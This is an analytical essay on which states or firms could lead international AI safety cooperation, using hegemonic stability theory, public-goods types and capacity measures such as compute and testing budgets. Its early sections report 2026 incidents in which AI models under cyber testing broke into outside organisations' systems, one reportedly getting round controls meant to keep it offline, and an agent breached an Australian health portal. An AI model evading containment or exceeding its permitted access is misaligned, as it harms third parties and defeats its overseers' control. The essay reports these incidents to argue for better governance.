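# Who Could Lead International Cooperation on AI Safety

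## What leadership means and why AI safety cooperation may need it

International cooperation on AI safety is joint work by governments, companies and research bodies to reduce cross-border dangers from advanced AI. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The usual proposals are for shared safety measures, which are safeguards that also benefit countries other than the one supplying them. Governments might jointly test new models, run a common system for reporting incidents, or verify that developers keep to agreed limits.

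Safety testing requires computing power, scarce staff and access to a model that its developer guards as a trade secret. A company that reports an incident reveals information that may embarrass it or help a competitor. Verification requires letting outsiders look at records or data centres, and it does little good if nobody acts on a breach. States and firms therefore have to settle who pays for each measure, who grants access and who enforces it. They could split these responsibilities equally, but they differ enormously in what they can contribute, and the first to contribute cannot be sure that anyone will join them.

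Few governments have much in place to build on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries against 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance and strategies outside the United States and China, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions it covered legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Both studies rely on published documents, so they may miss capacity that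 governments have not made public and overrate institutions that exist mainly on paper.

### Why national action falls short

Events in 2026 made these gaps harder to ignore. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had entered outside organisations' systems, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models got round controls meant to keep them offline. In the four cases Anthropic (2026) investigated, by contrast, a misconfigured test environment had left the models online, and they took harmful actions despite evidence that the systems were real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also had an incident that summer, so the problem affects government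 tests as well as company ones.

It matters for cooperation who could have known about the intrusions. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations knew about the first three until Anthropic reviewed its records, prompted by OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of its models' runs, and missed a fourth case that it found in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Governments and victims could not have done this search because Anthropic held the logs. Google's case dated from May, and the company confirmed it in September after a newspaper asked.

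Australia's experience shows the same problem from abroad. In June an internal OpenAI agent with a research task on medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, it emailed an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Australia's security agencies had failed to detect the breach, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026). Ministers described the data as not particularly sensitive.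 OpenAI might have warned Australia faster about a more serious breach, but it would still have decided when and how to do so.

Reporting laws in a developer's home jurisdiction only partly help governments elsewhere. According to Brookings, California requires frontier developers to disclose critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat. Someone would still have to pass the warning from that office to an affected ministry in another country, such as Australia.

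One could fairly object that these incidents make a weak case for international institutions. The four companies are all American, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Better American rules on test security might therefore prevent most similar incidents. Other countries have domestic options too. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that companies wanting to operate in Australia should have to follow Australian rules and provide regular updates on their evaluations.

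The objection is largely right about containing tests but weaker on reporting. An Australian rule can threaten a company's local business, but a small market may be worth little to the company, and the rule can't by itself give officials access to a foreign developer's logs. American rules don't reach Chinese developers. The 2026 cases therefore support a common reporting channel better than a world testing agency. However, the leaders of twenty countries and the EU, not including the United States or China, also called for common standards and verification in September, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

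### Stabilising leadership

Stabilising leadership means carrying a disproportionate share of the cost of a joint arrangement, predictably enough that others join and stay. A reporting channel, for example, needs someone to run it in bad years as well as good ones. Predictability matters as much as money because partners can't base their plans on a state that pays for one round of joint testing and then loses interest.

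To underwrite a measure is to guarantee its supply, with money, staff, access, information or enforcement, even when others contribute little. For instance, the underwriter of an incident-reporting system would keep it staffed and running even if half the members stopped paying. The idea draws heavily on hegemonic stability theory, which claims that international cooperation is most stable when one dominant state supplies its public goods. However, stabilising leadership need not come from one state, or from a state at all.

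Scholars of international institutions also use "leadership" for work that costs much less. In *Political leadership and regime formation*, Young (1991) distinguished structural leadership, which turns material power into bargaining leverage, from entrepreneurial leadership, which brokers the deal, and intellectual leadership, which supplies the ideas. A small country can broker an agreement on model testing, or draft its text, even if it can't pay for a single test. The agreement may well fail without that work, but it will also fail if nobody pays for the testing.

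### Leading and leadership

In *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, Fang and Zhang (2025), two scholars at universities in Beijing, distinguish leadership from being ahead in a technology. They define leadership as a process in which a state gains and keeps influence by setting and enforcing the rules, standards and frameworks that guide others' work. They think it is a mistake to use "AI leadership" to mean having the best models, as political speech usually does. They point out that Usain Bolt was the fastest sprinter in the world, but his rivals did not regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe, also an Olympic champion, became a leader of his sport later, when he ran its governing body and pushed through reforms.

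They also distinguish following a leader from buying or copying its technology. A follower aligns with the leader's rules or vision, while a buyer need not accept the seller's direction. Toyota studied Ford's assembly line, and Japanese firms imported American machinery, to compete with American industry. Whether a country follows depends on its technological and economic interests, and on politics and security. Huawei's case prompted the framework. The Chinese company's 5G equipment was cheap and performed well, yet several governments joined the United States in restricting or banning it, which a ranking of countries by technical strength can't explain.

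Fang and Zhang then applied the framework to the rivalry between the United States and China. They read AI policy documents from both countries for 2016 to 2025, looking first at domestic strategy, then at engagement abroad, and then at how other governments had responded. They argue that the United States attracts followers through open-source software tools, shared ethical principles and alliances. They also say it played a key part in the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 2019. More than fifty countries have adopted those principles. The United States kept its system open to partners while cutting off competitors. China works through infrastructure and technical standards. Its Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital investment abroad that began in 2015, had more than 130 projects, and by 2019 China had signed over 90 standards agreements with 52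 countries.

Other governments aligned with the United States, with China, or partly with both. Fang and Zhang find that the EU aligned with the United States, mainly for security reasons, and that Serbia aligned with China, which offered affordable technology and financing. Singapore's governance framework resembles American and OECD principles, but Chinese firms have supplied some of its surveillance systems. Fang and Zhang judge that the EU is ahead in AI regulation but is not a leader, since few countries outside it follow its model. They conclude that the rivalry will depend mostly on which power can attract and keep followers.

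The distinction is better than their evidence for it. They give no count of the documents and no coding scheme, so nobody could repeat the analysis to check it. Strategy papers are also a poor guide to what a government will pay for, and many of the American ones come from administrations that have since left office. Serbia fits their own definitions badly, because they mostly describe it buying Huawei systems on attractive terms, which they insist elsewhere does not count as following.

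Fang and Zhang's verdict on the EU is also debatable, because they counted only states as followers. Schwab and colleagues cite the view that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI will end up applying it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and building a different model for each market would cost too much. If that is right, the EU does have followers among firms.

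The basic point still holds, and it applies to safety with little adjustment. A country can build the best models in the world and find that nobody adopts its testing rules. Fang and Zhang expect leaders to provide public goods, but they do not address the hard questions about safety measures: how much a leader would give up to provide them, and whether it would continue once they began to slow its own companies.

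### Four tests for a candidate

An analyst can use four tests to judge any state or firm that might lead. The tests apply to one measure at a time, because a candidate that could run an incident database may be unable to help with verification.

1. Capacity: the candidate controls enough of the money, staff, access, information or enforcement power that the measure needs to keep it going when others give little.
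2. Willingness: the candidate has already accepted a real cost for the measure, or for one much like it, beyond endorsing its aims.
3. Credibility: others have good reason to expect the candidate to keep its commitment after a change of government or management, and when the rules bind the candidate itself.
4. Following: other states or firms have changed what they do, by adopting the rule, sending in reports or admitting testers, and they keep doing so when they could leave.

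The 2026 incidents show that an actor can have capacity, willingness or credibility without having all three. OpenAI had the capacity to report its incident because it held the records of what its agent had done. Australia had good reason to want a report but could not produce one. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four cases with wide access to transcripts and employees. This is fairly good evidence of willingness, since the company opened its records to outsiders who may criticise it. It is weaker evidence of credibility, because the initial agreement runs for only eight weeks and any extension needs Anthropic's consent.

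Whether others will follow is the hardest part of leadership to judge in advance. Governments can easily endorse principles, and many may sign without any of them changing its procedures. Past behaviour in comparable arrangements is usually the best evidence available.

### Who builds frontier models

Capacity is concentrated in a few places. As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers make the strongest models that anyone can download and run, which trail the American ones by some months. Developers elsewhere are further behind. Schwab and colleagues used the threshold in California's law, 10²⁶ computing operations in training, as their cutoff, and outside estimates as of 30 July put both Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below it.

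Other states have to deal with models from companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they can neither license nor tax. Some of these states still have considerable influence. A middle power in AI is a state outside the United States and China with enough wealth, expertise or supply-chain position to affect AI policy abroad. Supply-chain position matters because a country that builds no frontier models may still make something that the companies building them cannot easily buy elsewhere. Scholars of international relations disagree about what makes a state a middle power, variously citing military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how the state describes itself. Schwab and colleagues' own definition requires that a jurisdiction host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy their models or what developers must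 demonstrate.

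## Deciding which safety measures need a leader, and how many

Some safety measures work when one capable state or firm contributes most of the effort, while others fail if a single important participant stays out, however much everyone else spends. An analyst should therefore choose the measure before looking for someone to lead it. The classic argument for having a leader, and for having exactly one, comes from the history of the Great Depression.

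### Kindleberger's argument from the 1930s

Charles Kindleberger, an American economist who had helped to design the Marshall Plan, made the argument in his 1973 book *The World in Depression*. He concluded that the slump that began in 1929 went so deep and lasted so long because the world economy had nobody to stabilise it. Britain had done the job until 1913 but could no longer afford it, and the United States had the money but did not yet accept the responsibility. *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* (Eichengreen and DeLong, 2012) quotes his summary: "In 1929, the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't." A stabiliser would have kept its market open to goods that other countries were struggling to sell, made long-term loans abroad when private lending dried up, and supplied cash to banks in a panic.

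Kindleberger's main example was the banking crisis of 1931, which began in Vienna and spread to Berlin, then to London and New York. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) examines the institutions that might have stopped it. The Bank for International Settlements, a new bank for central banks, tried to organise rescue loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. France and the United States still thought of their responsibilities as national.

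Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, explain the logic behind the history. Economic stability is a public good, which means that everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, and one country's use leaves no less for others. A small or medium-sized country knows that its contribution will barely affect the outcome, so it is tempted to free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it. If every country does this, the world gets too little stability. Only a hegemon, a state far more powerful than the rest, has both the means and the motive to supply it alone. Kindleberger therefore concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

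Webb and Krasner also describe a rival version of the theory, based on security. It assumes that states compare their gains, so a powerful state may block an arrangement that would make it richer if a dangerous competitor would gain more. A hegemon can worry less about relative gains. The difference matters for AI because money can prevent free-riding but does little to reassure a government that fears helping a competitor.

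The theory's predictions have done poorly. In the mid-1970s Kindleberger and others warned that American decline would bring economic instability and closed markets. Webb and Krasner found that the American share of the rich countries' output had fallen from about 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970, yet trade kept growing faster than output and the system did not collapse. This was an imperfect test, because the decline had stopped by then and the United States still had by far the largest economy. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) find little evidence for the theory and note that scholars generalised it from just two cases, nineteenth-century Britain and the mid-twentieth-century United States.

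Kindleberger doubted that America would keep leading. According to Eichengreen and DeLong, he hoped for renewed American leadership, European leadership, or international institutions with real authority. He found the last of these the most attractive and perhaps the least likely. He feared that America and Europe would compete to lead, that one would be unable to lead and the other unwilling, or that each would veto the other's proposals and offer none of its own. The same outcomes are possible for AI, with China in Europe's place.

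### A small group in place of a hegemon

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory assumes that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. He thought the second assumption would probably fail. If a few large states can cooperate, a hegemon's decline may even produce a better result, with the benefits more fairly distributed. It is then useful to know the smallest number of actors who would gain from supplying a public good together even if nobody else contributes, a group Snidal calls a k-group.

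Suppose a joint centre for testing AI models costs 10 units a year. Five states, A to E, would gain 7, 6, 3, 1 and 1 units from it, whether or not they paid.

| Who pays | Combined gain | Left after paying 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 7 | −3 |
| A and B | 13 | 3 |
| B, C, D and E | 11 | 1 |
| C, D and E | 5 | −5 |
| All five | 18 | 8 |

Nobody would pay for the whole centre, because even A gains only 7. A and B can split the cost and both come out ahead, for instance if A pays 5.5 and B pays 4.5. They are the smallest sufficient group. C, D and E get 5 units without paying, which may annoy A and B, but the deal still benefits them both.

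If A refuses, the other four can still fund the centre, with only 1 unit to spare. If E then left as well, the rest would break even, and without C they would lose money. Each remaining member could therefore threaten to leave unless it got a better deal. C, D and E can't fund the centre on their own, so it can survive the loss of either large state, but not both.

The example also shows why a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation. If A gained 12 units, it would pay for the centre alone, and the others could contribute nothing. If A's gain fell to 7, it would no longer pay alone, but B is large enough to share the cost.

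In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed with Snidal that cooperation can outlive a hegemon, but they called his defence of the point ill-founded and built a different model to support it. In practice, governments know their gains only roughly, and A may hold back in the hope that B will find other partners. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of the G7 group of rich democracies, argues that a "group hegemon" needs an institution to shape its members' behaviour, because power and global interests alone do not make them work together.

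Kindleberger (1988) thought the International Monetary Fund decided too slowly to be a lender of last resort, which may have to act within hours. He preferred the network through which central banks had lent each other currency since 1961, but it worked only when the banks with strong currencies led, and it weakened whenever one of them seemed to be holding back. Whoever sets up an emergency channel for AI incidents would face the same choice between a slow body with many members and a quick one that depends on a few.

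### Institutions that outlast their founder

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted that a hegemon often plays an important and sometimes crucial part in creating international arrangements, citing the economic institutions that took shape under American leadership after the Second World War. However, he questioned how relevant hegemonic cooperation would be in the future. In Stone and colleagues' summary of his alternative, states that expect to deal with each other repeatedly have reason to keep their promises, and institutions help by making agreements easier to reach and breaches easier to spot. The world trade regime had no enforcement powers before 1995, yet it supported cooperation by making clear what members expected of one another.

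Keohane's argument is of limited help to AI safety because it explains how existing institutions survive, and AI safety has few of them. Stone and colleagues observe that building an institution is itself collective action that somebody has to organise. In Keohane's own account, the hegemon organises it. An incident-reporting body might need a dominant sponsor in its first year but not after ten years, when members rely on its data.

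The size of the leader may also affect what kind of institution emerges. In Stone and colleagues' model, the leading state chooses how much to demand of its partners, knowing that a high demand will drive some away. A very powerful leader invests in institutions and settles on a narrow group that contributes heavily, while a weaker leader gathers a broader group and asks less of each member. If this carries over to AI, a world without a dominant power should produce agreements that many states sign but that require little of them. However, the result comes from mathematics and simulation, and the model assumes that states have full information about each other, which AI developers lack.

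### Leaders that coerce

Snidal separated a "benevolent" strand of the theory, in which the hegemon contributes more than its share and lets others benefit, from a "coercive" one, in which it makes others contribute and may write the rules to suit itself. Stone and colleagues trace the same disagreement through later work. Robert Gilpin held that dominant powers build their own interests into international institutions, and John Conybeare argued that hegemons may have the strongest incentive to exploit weaker states. Joanne Gowa replied that hegemons could be restrained by concern for their reputation.

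The worry applies to AI. Researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI in Beijing and other institutions suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) that a great power might supply safety standards that mostly serve its own interests and preserve its technological lead. A state that tested everyone's models would also learn a lot about its competitors.

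Stabilising leadership requires a state to carry a disproportionate share of the cost, so a state that forces others to pay for its rules isn't providing it, even if it brings order. But a leader that never applies pressure will struggle with some measures. If one careless developer can undo everyone else's work, paying more into the common fund achieves nothing unless somebody can also make that developer change its behaviour.

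### How contributions combine

The testing centre in the example is a case of summation, where contributions add up and a unit from E is worth as much as a unit from A. A leader can therefore make up for what others fail to give, and a small group can do so if no single actor is rich enough.

The result of a best-shot measure depends on the largest single effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in models, ten weaker attempts elsewhere add little, so a single leader may be enough, provided that it shares what it finds. The result of a weakest-link measure depends on the smallest effort, just as a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest section. A leader gains nothing by building its own section higher, so it has to pay to raise the lowest one or press its owner to do so.

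Most real cases are less clear-cut. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) argues that softer versions, which it calls "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, are common in international problems such as disease control and fighting computer viruses. The smallest effort matters most for weaker-link goods and the largest matters most for better-shot goods, but the other efforts also contribute.

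The main AI safety measures can be sorted roughly as follows.

| Measure | How contributions mainly combine | Leadership it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Best shot | One strong actor that shares its results |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link | A standard-setter able to help or press careless developers |
| Testing capacity | Summation | A small group of funders, with access to models |
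| Incident reporting | Summation for learning, weakest link for urgent warnings | A dependable host, and every major developer for warnings |
| Limits on development | Weakest link | Every state whose developers could break the limit |

### Where the sorting is disputed

Safety research is the clearest candidate for a single leader. Blomquist and colleagues mention possible breakthroughs such as techniques for making models more robust and mathematical methods of verifying systems. But much research is cumulative, which makes it closer to summation. A discovery also does little good until developers use it, so a best-shot problem in research can become a weakest-link problem in deployment.

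Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. Only developers whose models are comparable to the best need to meet the highest security standard, because a theft from a minor laboratory does not expose the best models. Attackers will look for the worst-guarded copy among those developers, which suggests that the group is only as secure as its weakest link. Because some developers publish their weights, good security can protect only the lead that closed models have over open ones.

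Testing capacity fits summation because additional testers can cover more models, more languages and more kinds of danger. But one good piece of testing software can serve everybody, and the international network of AI safety institutes has already used tools from Britain and Singapore in a joint exercise. Blomquist and colleagues place testing standards among measures that need combined effort, but also warn that developers may move to countries with lighter rules. This is a weakest-link problem, which generous funding from the largest members won't solve.

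Blomquist and colleagues treat monitoring as a weakest-link measure too, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, much as a disease can spread from one country that fails to detect it. They are right about urgent warnings. In the Medicare case, no number of reports from other companies could have replaced OpenAI's own. But for learning how models fail, summation seems the better description, since a database with reports from most developers is still useful if a few stay silent.

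### When both large states must submit

The calculation is different for limits on development. Suppose the five states from the earlier example want to cap the size of training runs, and inspections cost 10 units a year. The gains are again 7, 6, 3, 1 and 1, but all the developers able to exceed the cap are in A and B, so no state gains anything unless both comply.

B, C, D and E can still raise the money, but they would get nothing for it, because A's developers would remain free to train whatever they liked. The group that could replace A at the testing centre therefore cannot replace it here. A and B each have a veto, so A can no longer stay out and still benefit from an arrangement that the others pay for.

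States that submit to restraint also lose some freedom to develop AI, however. Suppose this loss amounts to 3 units each for A and B. Their net gains fall to 4 and 3, which together no longer cover the inspections. If C joins them they break even, and with D as well they have 1 unit to spare. Smaller states that could never replace A or B can therefore make the agreement worthwhile by helping to pay for it. But if A lost 6 units instead of 3, the net gains of all five states would total only 9 units, and the inspections cost 10.

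Of the four tests of a candidate, capacity may be the main hurdle for a testing centre. The main hurdle for a cap is getting the states it would restrict most to accept it and to trust each other to comply.

### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues classify only part of AI safety as a public good. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits every country, but the computing power, money and specialists that produce it are scarce, and whoever controls them can withhold them. Knowledge falls in between, because a company can keep a safety technique secret for a while, but such findings have tended to spread through open publication.

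They also see dangers in the label. Calling safety everybody's responsibility may weaken the case for holding leading developers and their governments to account. Companies may invest less in safety research if they must bear the cost and give away the results. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development, as many suspected of emissions limits in climate negotiations. Blomquist and colleagues sensibly add that an international agreement on a safeguard may waste time if individual organisations can implement it by themselves. Cutting test environments off from the internet is probably one such safeguard.

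Their most important point is that safety and capability overlap. Work that makes a model safer may also make it more useful, and some safety work requires an advanced model. They call this the "safety-capability paradox". They argue that incident procedures, testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and access controls can be kept fairly separate from capabilities, but that alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are much harder to separate.

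These lists don't separate the measures cleanly. Evaluation frameworks appear on both, depending on whether they require sophisticated AI reasoning. Tools for interpreting what happens inside a model serve first as an example of the overlap and later as work that developers could credibly separate. An analyst would do better to judge each technique individually than to rely on its category.

This overlap weakens the simple argument for leadership in research. One country may be able to fund the breakthrough that everyone needs but refuse to share it, because the same method would improve a rival's models. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that advanced countries outside the main rivalries could act as "safety entrepreneurs", but concede that the states with the strongest AI are currently competing.

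### What rivals can work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines that problem one technical area at a time. It asks whether joint work would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals. It considers cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations harder but does not advise governments to avoid it.

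Verification suits international cooperation because it usually checks an existing claim. A developer might state how much computing power it used in a training run, and an inspector could confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and security systems, and a rival that helped design the checks could plant a flaw that let it fake compliance. Developing the tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make such sabotage harder.

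Protocols mostly record what all sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what an incident report should contain. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights without revealing their actual defences. The main danger is political, because states and companies often use standard-setting to favour themselves.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety research can also train more capable models. The risk of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content reveals little that a government needs to protect, but testing its ability to mount cyberattacks may reveal secrets. The techniques that draw out a model's best performance can also directly help a rival improve its own models.

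These ratings are the researchers' judgements. They compare the risks of each kind of cooperation, but don't measure how much good it would do. The ratings are fairly encouraging for limits on development, because those limits would depend on the verification methods that rivals can most safely build together. They are less encouraging for joint testing. The 2026 intrusions made cyber capabilities an obvious subject for joint tests, but tests of those capabilities are among the hardest for rivals to share.

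A state has given safety technology to its main adversary at least once before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this to a clear shared interest in avoiding accidents, and to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

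## Measuring who has the capacity to underwrite a measure

After choosing a measure, an analyst needs to find out who holds the resources it requires. A capacity table shows this with one row per candidate and one column per resource. The columns are frontier models, computing power, chip design and fabrication, lithography and memory, public testing institutes, money, and legal power over developers. It is best not to add the columns into a single score, because more of one resource can't always make up for the lack of another. For example, a government without access to a model can't test it, however many chips it has.

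Each entry also needs a date and an owner. Figures quickly become outdated. *AI chips*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Ownership matters because most of these resources belong to companies, and a government may have little say over how companies use them.

### Frontier models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch AI's researchers hand-pick models that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are widely cited, and they keep adding older ones. South Korea's science ministry, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), has since put the three largest totals for 2025 at 59, 35 and 8. The count is a poor measure of frontier capability because a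 widely cited small model counts as much as the strongest model.

It is more useful to measure how many months one country's models trail another's. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) collected estimates up to October, including one from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that put the American lead at about 6.5 months. The institute reasoned that the United States had about sixteen times as much computing power for training, which would normally give it a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Since the strongest models with downloadable weights are Chinese, half a year is also a reasonable first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones.

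The gap depends on the task, however. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March. But a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, was significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models that developers use internally.

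### Computing power

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. The unit ignores memory and software, which also affect what a chip can do. Stanford HAI estimated from company revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports that the world total was 17.1 million at the end of 2025. By May 2026 the total had reached about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

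Estimates of China's share of AI computing power run from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records, which show where chips end up, and found that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper, put the United States at 75% and China at 15%, counting only the systems in its dataset.

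*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the widest definition. It added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, or roughly 14% of the world total. A colleague who worked backwards from what China's models need got nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk was confident only that the figure was right to within an order of magnitude. Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025.

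Rented chips make it even harder to tell whose computing power is whose. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November that about a fifth of China's supply is abroad, as is a third of the supply that Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. An inspector who wanted to verify a training run there would need the tenant's records and Malaysia's permission to enter. The United States also has influence over such sites, because a rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a small cluster.

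A few companies own most of the American share, which makes it less of a national resource. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from such companies, so a check on their training runs would involve the owner of the data centre as well as the developer.

### Chips, lithography and memory

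Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the leading designs. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly and comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) gives rough market shares for the narrower stages. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Two South Korean firms have about 88% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies over 90% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing. Closelooknet is a small analysis website, so its percentages are best treated as approximate, but Brookings lists much the same strengths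 for Europe, Japan and South Korea.

China is trying to replace these suppliers but remains far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the main constraint for now. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Money

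Stanford HAI reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion that went to Chinese ones. The figures come from Quid, a data firm, and cover venture capital and private equity deals for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude government money and what established companies spend from their own profits.

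Both omissions make China look poorer than it is. Chinese state guidance funds, which invest for profit and to further government priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or just under $8 billion a year if spread evenly. With that annual average added to China's private figure, the United States would still have about fourteen times as much, although the funds probably spent more in the later years. The gap in capital spending is smaller. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection for 2026 of about $764 billion for the five large American companies and $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, or between seven and eight to one.

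Little of this money is available for safety or belongs to governments. Stanford HAI counted $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, less than a tenth of what private investors spent in 2025 alone.

### Testing institutes

Public testing is the only column in which Britain leads the United States. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before their release. That early access depends on the companies, which are mostly American.

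The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November. The centre has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, and has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told AP that the move could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more influence and funding. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

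Budgets are easier to compare than skill, but a good entry in this column would also record how many people can design a difficult test, which models they may examine, and how long they have before release. Access and time matter more each year because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about their largest models, such as the size of their training datasets.

### Legal power over developers

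The United States has more legal power over frontier developers than any other state but uses it unevenly. President Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days. The order rules out treating the scheme as a licensing requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill introduced in November would make reviews by the National Security Agency mandatory.

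Export law already goes much further. According to Brookings, a directive issued in the same month as the voluntary order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A state that can impose such controls could presumably also require companies to report incidents.

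China has similar power over its own developers. The EU can impose obligations on any company that sells models there. Most other governments can do little more than restrict access to their own markets.

### The completed table

The table below uses one source per column where possible. The computing shares are Epoch AI's customs-based figures, in which everyone outside the United States and China has 18% combined. A dash means there is no comparable figure or no major supplier.

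| | Notable models, 2025 | Computing power | Chip design and fabrication | Lithography and memory | Public testing | Private AI investment, 2025 | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
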